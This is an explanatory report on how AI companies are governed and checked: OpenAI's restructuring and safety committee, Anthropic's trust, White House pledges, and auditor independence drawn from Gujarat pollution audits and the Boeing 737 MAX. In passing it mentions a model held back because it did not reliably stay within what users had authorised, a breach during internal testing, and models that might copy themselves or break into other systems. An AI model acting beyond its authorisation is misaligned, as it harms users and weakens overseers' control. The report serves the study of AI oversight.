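Toner and McCauley were generalising from a single case, in which they had lost. The old board also handled the dismissal badly. Murati had serious complaints about Altman but wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared that the company would fall apart. Giving one might have kept more of the staff on the board's side, but it would not have restored the employees' share sale or led Microsoft to withdraw its job offers. The episode supports a slightly narrower conclusion than the one Toner and McCauley drew: a nonprofit board is least reliable when its decision threatens to destroy most of the company's value.

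### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI soon tried to end the nonprofit's control. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, October 2024) described a plan to adopt a more normal corporate structure, which would let the company raise more money and give Altman shares. Investors made some of their funding conditional on such a change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut a planned $40 billion funding round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

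The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After both officials pressed it, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed its restructuring in October 2025.

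The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The company no longer caps shareholders' returns. Instead, the foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*.

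The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that only it holds. These shares let it appoint and remove any of the company's directors, though others can also remove directors, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell most of its assets. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

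The conditions on safety are stronger than those on ownership. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions in this area. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model could be released under OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

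The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all of the company's board meetings and see its safety information, but cannot be one of its directors. The foundation had a year to add another director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year and give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent.

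The main weakness is that the foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that this greatly undermines the foundation's power over the company's directors, since the foundation's directors would mostly have to dismiss themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), six of the foundation's ten directors had business ties to OpenAI or its market by September 2026. Two of them, appointed in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

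The foundation also has a financial conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain estimates that the foundation's stake in the company is worth between $190 billion and $220 billion. If halting a release reduced the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion, roughly twice the minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. Its safety committee is not allowed to consider that loss, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did.

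### Whether the committee has used its power

The committee has delayed models, though possibly none in 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the committee had met no pushback. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, when or for how long. The requests may have been important, or the company may have accepted them because they disrupted its plans very little.

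In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, announced the reasons. The statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee, so the decision is not evidence that the committee used its power.

The Hugging Face breach exposed another problem because it happened during internal testing, before a committee would normally decide on a release. The committee also has authority over development, but it can act only on what it knows, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both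 boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Caputo had identified the same weakness two years earlier. The board relied for its information on an internal safety group that the chief executive appointed. He suggested borrowing from independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can lose their jobs only for misconduct or a similar cause. A company's board would have to ratify appointments to the safety group, whose members would be protected from dismissal and paid from a separate fund. None of the published conditions of the restructuring requires this arrangement.

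The foundation strengthened the committee in September 2026 by adding Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which fulfils the condition about another separate director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre but will now stay out of all model evaluations there, so a public body that checks OpenAI has lost some of his help.

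### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic instead created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which began in 2023 with five trustees: Christiano; Jason Matheny, the head of RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; and Zach Robinson, from the effective altruism movement, which promotes using evidence to do the most good. The trustees choose their own successors. Matheny and Christiano soon left, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025. The trustees' appointments to Anthropic's board include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

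| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | About a quarter of the company | None for the trustees |
| Choice of directors | All of them | A growing number, eventually a majority |
| Power over releases | Its safety committee can halt any release | No general power to halt a release |
| Who can change its powers | The foundation's board, after notice to the states for major changes | Trustees and company together, or a large majority of stockholders alone |

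Anthropic's trustees have less reason than the foundation to worry about the share price, but the company's stockholders have a formal way to overrule them. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic described this as a precaution, since the trust was an experiment. That is reasonable protection against incompetent trustees, but stockholders could also use it against competent ones whose decisions cost them money.

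Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, who doubts that either structure will restrain the profit motive. The trust has not yet faced a public confrontation like OpenAI's, so there is little evidence of how it would handle one.

### What a formal power is worth

In 2023 OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but it did not legally control much of what made the company valuable. The staff could resign, and Microsoft supplied the computing power and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have kept control of a company with fewer than 100 employees. Everyone involved knew this, so the staff and Microsoft did not have to carry out their threats.

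The committee can delay a model more easily than the board can dismiss the chief executive, because few people will resign over a delay of a few weeks. This may be why Kolter met no pushback. But employees and investors lose more money the longer a delay lasts, and a halt that let competitors overtake OpenAI could prompt threats like those of 2023. The committee's power is therefore probably most useful when a delay would be moderately expensive, and weakest when it is especially important to stop a model.

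Staff can also threaten to leave because a company is too reckless. But Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left in the year after the board changed. As more of them leave, this threat becomes less effective, and those who remain are likely to be more comfortable with the company's direction.

OpenAI's employees could escape its board by moving to Microsoft in a weekend, but the company cannot easily move out of reach of the attorneys general of both Delaware and California. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control in 2025 because officials in those states objected to its original plan. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued both the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face breach.

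## Promises made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

State officials could bargain with OpenAI because they had legal power over it. The White House has mostly relied on voluntary promises from AI companies instead, including a broad set in July 2023 under Joe Biden and another in September 2026 under Donald Trump.

### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a three-page list of eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. The commitments ranged from testing new models to helping with climate change. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

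Parts of the text were fairly specific. The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would look for dangers in major new models, including whether the models could help with biological weapons, aid hacking or copy themselves. They also promised to give access to model weights only to staff whose jobs required it. Other parts were so broad that it is hard to imagine breaking them. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy.

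The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release new models for some time before the promises applied to it. In September the White House changed the promises to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments, and the companies faced no penalty for breaking them. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

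### How well the companies kept them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

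The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and where they fail | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
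| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, with outside help | 35% |
| Support work on major social problems and teach people about AI | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every kind of danger named in the commitments. The 92% average at the top of the table is inflated because companies that don't generate sound or images got full marks by default. The eight that do averaged 84%.

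The lowest average, 23%, is uncertain because the paper gives Palantir two different scores for protecting weights, full marks in its table of results and zero in its text. If zero is right, the average falls to 17%.

The study's main limit is that it used only public evidence. Apart from public reports, the companies never promised to publish anything, so a zero means that the researchers found no proof, and the company may still have kept its promise. This matters most for security, where companies have good reason not to describe their measures in detail. But some companies published a little about their security without obvious harm, so the others could probably have done the same.

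The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect. Still, the researchers were stricter than some companies were with themselves. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers rejected this because the promise meant sharing something that wasn't already public.

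It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. The researchers suspect that the July group's ordinary business already fit the commitments better. If so, the companies would have done much of what the study measured even if they hadn't signed.

They recommended that future pledges state exactly what would count as keeping a promise, fit each company's business, and have companies publish evidence, perhaps in a report six months after signing.

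### The retreat from promises to pause

The 2023 commitments required companies to test their models but did not specify what they had to do if a model failed. Several companies addressed this in their own safety frameworks by promising to pause development if a model became too dangerous.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and on a survey that five of the companies completed.

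Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Elon Musk's company xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It failed, as did DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts".

The institute is not neutral, since in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When it released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Several of the reviewers share this concern. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was warning a United Nations conference about AI that same week. A panel of industry engineers might have given higher grades, particularly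 for plans to keep control of systems more capable than people, where every company did badly.

The finding about broken promises depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare Anthropic's 2023 policy with version 3.0, or read the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements when a competitor releases a risky model. The index also reports that at least four of the largest developers have retreated from their promises, as one would expect from the argument about competition.

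Mistral, which had not completed the survey, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download. It said that its customers can add the controls they need, and that it saw a danger in a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Outsiders can examine an open model more easily than a closed one, but people who download a model to do harm will not add controls.

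### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 promises.

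The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page accord. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" must both check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board then receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

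| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test new models and share information about their risks | Monitor models and have others check the monitoring |
| Detail | Eight commitments, some specific | Four layers of control, with no standard for any of them |
| Who checks | Nobody | An internal team, an outsider and a board committee |
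| Reports to the public | Yes, on major new models | None required |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The Accord improves on the 2023 promises by naming people to check compliance, adding a duty to fix problems and covering training. Promises about public releases would not have helped much against the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing. But the Accord leaves out the earlier promises to share information about risks with governments, protect model weights and report to the public. Judged by the advice of Wang and colleagues, it is also less precise than the 2023 text and harder for outsiders to verify.

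Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, raises the possibility that a company that broke it could still get into legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead the public, but it would probably have to show that a company had done so, which is difficult when the promise is as vague as "robust internal controls".

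### Who counts as an independent auditor

The Accord does not define an "independent external auditor or evaluator", although much of its value depends on that phrase. An auditor usually compares a company's practices with a written standard, while an evaluator may test the model itself. Since the Accord accepts either, a company could comply by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that staff had followed the company's procedures, without anyone outside the company testing the model.

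The outsider also has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a filter to stop half of all requests for help with a biological weapon, and the filter stops half, an auditor could honestly approve it, even though most people would think it far too weak.

In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord also doesn't explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under its wording, a firm could help design a company's safeguards and then assess them. The firm could also agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review, and customers might take the favourable report as approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and reports that list what the assessment excluded.

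The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Stricter rules about who may audit AI would probably bring her firm more business. Still, the gap she describes is easy to confirm. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

Londono sees an advantage in this flexibility because companies can choose auditors without waiting for the government to license any. This is reasonable while the field is so new. A strict licensing rule in 2026 could have excluded some of the small nonprofits that know most about testing models, because few of them have the credentials of an established audit firm. But the government could have let companies choose their auditors and still barred them from reviewing their own work.

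By early December 2026, the Accord had mostly produced a timetable. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and announced several dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for setting up controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

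Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors will check. An auditor could use that month to argue for better standards, but one who wants the contract renewed may not argue very hard. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by signing contracts with evaluators who will work inside the company. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the deadlines are official but the Accord is nonbinding, so a company can miss a deadline without breaking any law.

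### The case for self-policing

The administration wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and thinks companies can manage the risks themselves. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms offered to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also announced a federal Super Intelligence Force to keep the country in the lead and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities.

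KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October as "ebullient" about the White House's approach. They stand to save money from fewer rules. But compliance is also a heavier burden for a new company than for Google, and detailed rules can quickly go out of date.

Zuckerberg defended the Accord in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, writing that several layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. He has a point, since most companies promised neither board committees nor outside audits in 2023. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the Accord's steps into law eventually, so the Accord could be a trial run for regulation.

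These are good reasons to let companies write detailed rules and change them quickly, but weaker reasons to let companies decide whether to follow them. A legal duty to hire a properly independent auditor would leave the technical details just as flexible.

### A common industry body

A company that adopts strict rules may lose customers to one that does not. In a July 2026 essay, Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body and called for a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing advanced models.

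Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing such a body before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, writes that the body would test advanced models before release. Musk suggested instead that American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill to do this and little desire to flatter each other, but they would also gain from delaying a competitor or learning how its model works.

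Thomas (2026), a law student at Harvard, sets out a detailed version based on American finance in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas starts from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Firms must belong to it to trade, and their fees pay for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its rules. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the Commission has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need the Commission's approval first, which often takes a few months.

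Under Thomas's proposal for AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join an industry body. That body would be built from the Frontier Model Forum, an existing safety association that includes most of the leading American developers. Each company would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties.

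Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological danger. The developer would have to run further tests and hand over the results. If the results were bad, it would have to make the model safer or withhold it. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that competitors write the rule together.

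Compulsory membership would remove the fear of being undercut. Voluntary pledges can't do this, because rivals can stay out. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and seven other companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with six governments, promising to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. An American statute would bring in Google and Meta but would not stop Chinese developers from undercutting them all abroad.

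Even if every competitor joined, the members would share an interest in light rules. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company whose rival is about to launch will accept a risk of up to 15%, because waiting would cost it $3 billion and a disaster would cost it at most $20 billion. If a common rule makes both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other, and waiting costs each only $1 billion. Both would then support a rule against releases with a risk above 5%. But society would want them to wait at any risk above 0.4%, because waiting would cost the two companies $2 billion in total, while a disaster would cost society $500 billion.

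So a common rule would make both companies more careful, but it would still be far too loose if they wrote it purely for profit. Finance has had a similar problem. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profits on each trade high at their customers' expense. Thomas notes that the scandal led the Commission to require more diverse governing boards, with some seats reserved for the public.

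An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas concedes that this concentrates power, and wants strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. He thinks a dozen companies would be much easier to watch than thousands of brokers. He worries less that the leaders would use the rules to keep newcomers out, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little to that. This is probably true of direct competitors, but it is less reassuring for a company like Mistral, whose rivals might decide that releasing a model for anyone to download is unsafe.

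Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but cannot by themselves change a company's behaviour. She wants common ways to measure risk and a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

American antitrust law is the other obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell, so if three of the largest developers agreed to hold back their models, a court might treat them as a cartel, whatever their reasons. Thomas's plan avoids this problem because Congress would authorise the coordination, as it has in finance. Without such a law, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could probably share testing methods with fairly little legal risk, but agreeing to delay their products would be much riskier.

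## What happens when the inspected choose and pay the inspector

Under the White House Accord, each AI company chooses and pays its own outside auditor. This is called the auditee-pays model, and financial auditing uses it too. The worry is that an auditor who gives a client a failing result will lose that client. For a long time, most research on this problem was theoretical. Then a team of economists ran an experiment on factories in western India.

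### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied Gujarat, an industrial state with some of India's most polluted rivers. Since 1996 a court had required heavily polluting plants there to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board.

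The board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and some paid as little as $200, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

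The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money |
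| Fee | Negotiated, about $480 on average | Set in advance, about $900 in the first year |
| Re-checks | Hardly any | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what they should have found under both systems.

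### What the new system changed

The old system produced much false information. For airborne particles such as soot and dust, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the re-checks put only 19% there. A number just under the limit was presumably safe to invent, because it made the plant look compliant without seeming too good to be true.

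Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by roughly 80%, to about 5%, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

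Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Water pollution fell most, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

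The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings and account for much of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real, including the plants' records of earlier violations. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

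Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They call these figures far from definitive.

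### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. The pollution that auditors reported under it fell through the first year, then jumped just when the bonuses began in the second. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also have helped on their own. Under the old system, auditors whose clients had recently been re-checked began to report more accurately, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

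Comparing each firm with itself also rules out a lack of money as the reason for auditors' poor work. If money had been the problem, the higher fees would have improved their work for all their clients, including those under the old system.

None of this isolates the effect of no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Random assignment might have produced most of the improvement, or it might have achieved little without the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If only pay had risen, auditors would probably have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants. Re-checks alone would have been a weak deterrent, because auditors known for leniency would still have won business.

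### Why an auditor passes a failing client

A simple inequality explains why the parts fit together. Let F be the future fees an auditor will lose if it fails the client, p the chance that someone catches a false pass, and L what the auditor loses if that happens, through fines, lawsuits and the departure of other clients. The auditor is tempted to pass a failing client when

F > p × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false pass would keep a client worth $25 million in future fees, and that the auditor has a 10% chance of being caught and losing $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so a false pass leaves the auditor $15 million better off on average. To remove the temptation, the chance of detection would have to rise above 25%, or the loss above $250 million.

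If the client no longer chooses the auditor, the auditor loses no future fees by failing the client, so F falls to zero. The expected loss from lying is still $10 million, so honesty becomes the better choice even though the auditor is no more likely to be caught.

| | Gain from a false pass | Expected loss | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, 10% chance of detection | $25 million | $10 million | Pass the client |
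| Client chooses, 30% chance of detection | $25 million | $30 million | Report honestly |
| Client does not choose, 10% chance of detection | Nothing | $10 million | Report honestly |
| Client does not choose, no chance of detection, $1 million saved by skipping tests | $1 million | Nothing | Pass without testing |

The last row shows why independence isn't enough. An auditor with no reason to please the client may still skip work for even a small saving if nobody checks. Re-checks also make bribery more expensive. With a 10% chance of detection, a client would have to offer more than $10 million for a false pass, and with a 20% chance, more than $20 million.

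A client that cannot dismiss its auditor faces the opposite danger, because the auditor could demand extra money for a good report. Setting the fee in advance makes this harder.

Many auditors do not calculate as coldly as the inequality implies. Some would refuse to sign a false report at any price. Others might never consciously lie but come to see things the client's way after years of working together. In both cases, removing the client's power over future fees makes honest work easier.

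### What India adopted

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the Pollution Control Board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but needed the court's permission. It put the first two into practice in January 2015. By 2019 it still had not started independent re-checks at the plants, and its officials were reading the audit reports themselves. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

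We therefore can't use the experiment to judge how well Gujarat's present system works. An auditor who skips the measurements no longer risks a visit from an engineering college ten days later. The board can still compare reports and look for suspicious patterns, but a carefully invented number is hard to spot without a site visit.

The plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and software picks the auditor at random. This is a useful precedent for AI because it suggests that industry can fund its own inspection without choosing the inspectors. But this arrangement differs from the central pool in the experiment, so nobody has tested it as thoroughly.

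Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. Neither state had Gujarat's court order or its existing supply of auditors. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require the random assignment of registered auditors and bar them from auditing their own work, a safeguard that the White House Accord lacks. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, so companies may still choose the auditor in some cases.

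### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Gujarat's board relied on private auditors partly because it had too few inspectors. Regulators with the same problem sometimes delegate work to the company itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether American aircraft are safe to fly, authorises a unit of Boeing employees to do some of this work on its behalf. During much of the development of the 737 MAX, the unit's lead administrator was also a Boeing vice president, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

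The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators found that new flight-control software, known as MCAS, contributed to both crashes. It could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and a single failed sensor could trigger it by mistake.

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of this software until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its staff were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

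Gujarat's auditors often reported false numbers. The main problem with the MAX was subtler, because both Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* notes. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the certificate, but officials would first have had to recognise the danger, and they depended heavily on Boeing's own account of its software to do so. OpenAI's old board had depended on its chief executive for information in much the same way.

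The House committee went further, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight," which it attributed to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so some caution about its tone is reasonable. The inspector general's office, a watchdog inside the FAA's own department, used milder language but agreed that oversight had been weak.

Delegation still has a strong practical case. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA would need far more staff to replace them. Flying had also become much safer over the two decades before the crashes. There is also no control group, as there was in Gujarat, to show whether government engineers working alone would have caught the fault.

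Taking the work back did not guarantee independence either. When the FAA tested pilots' reactions in a simulator before letting the MAX fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the tests, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation. More than five years after the second crash, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories.

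### How much of this applies to AI

Firms that test AI systems have almost the same incentives as the auditor. There are only a few frontier developers, so a testing firm that loses one as a client may lose a large part of its income. A small firm also has less to lose than the $100 million in the example. If it is worth $5 million and the chance of detection is 10%, its expected loss is $500,000, and a single contract could easily be worth more than that. But an evaluator's reputation may be its most valuable asset, and a public failure could put it out of business.

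An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still be tempted to soften its findings. If it depends on the developer for early access to models, it could lose that access after a harsh report, and with it much of its ability to do useful work. Paying evaluators from a central pool of money would not solve this unless developers also had to give them access.

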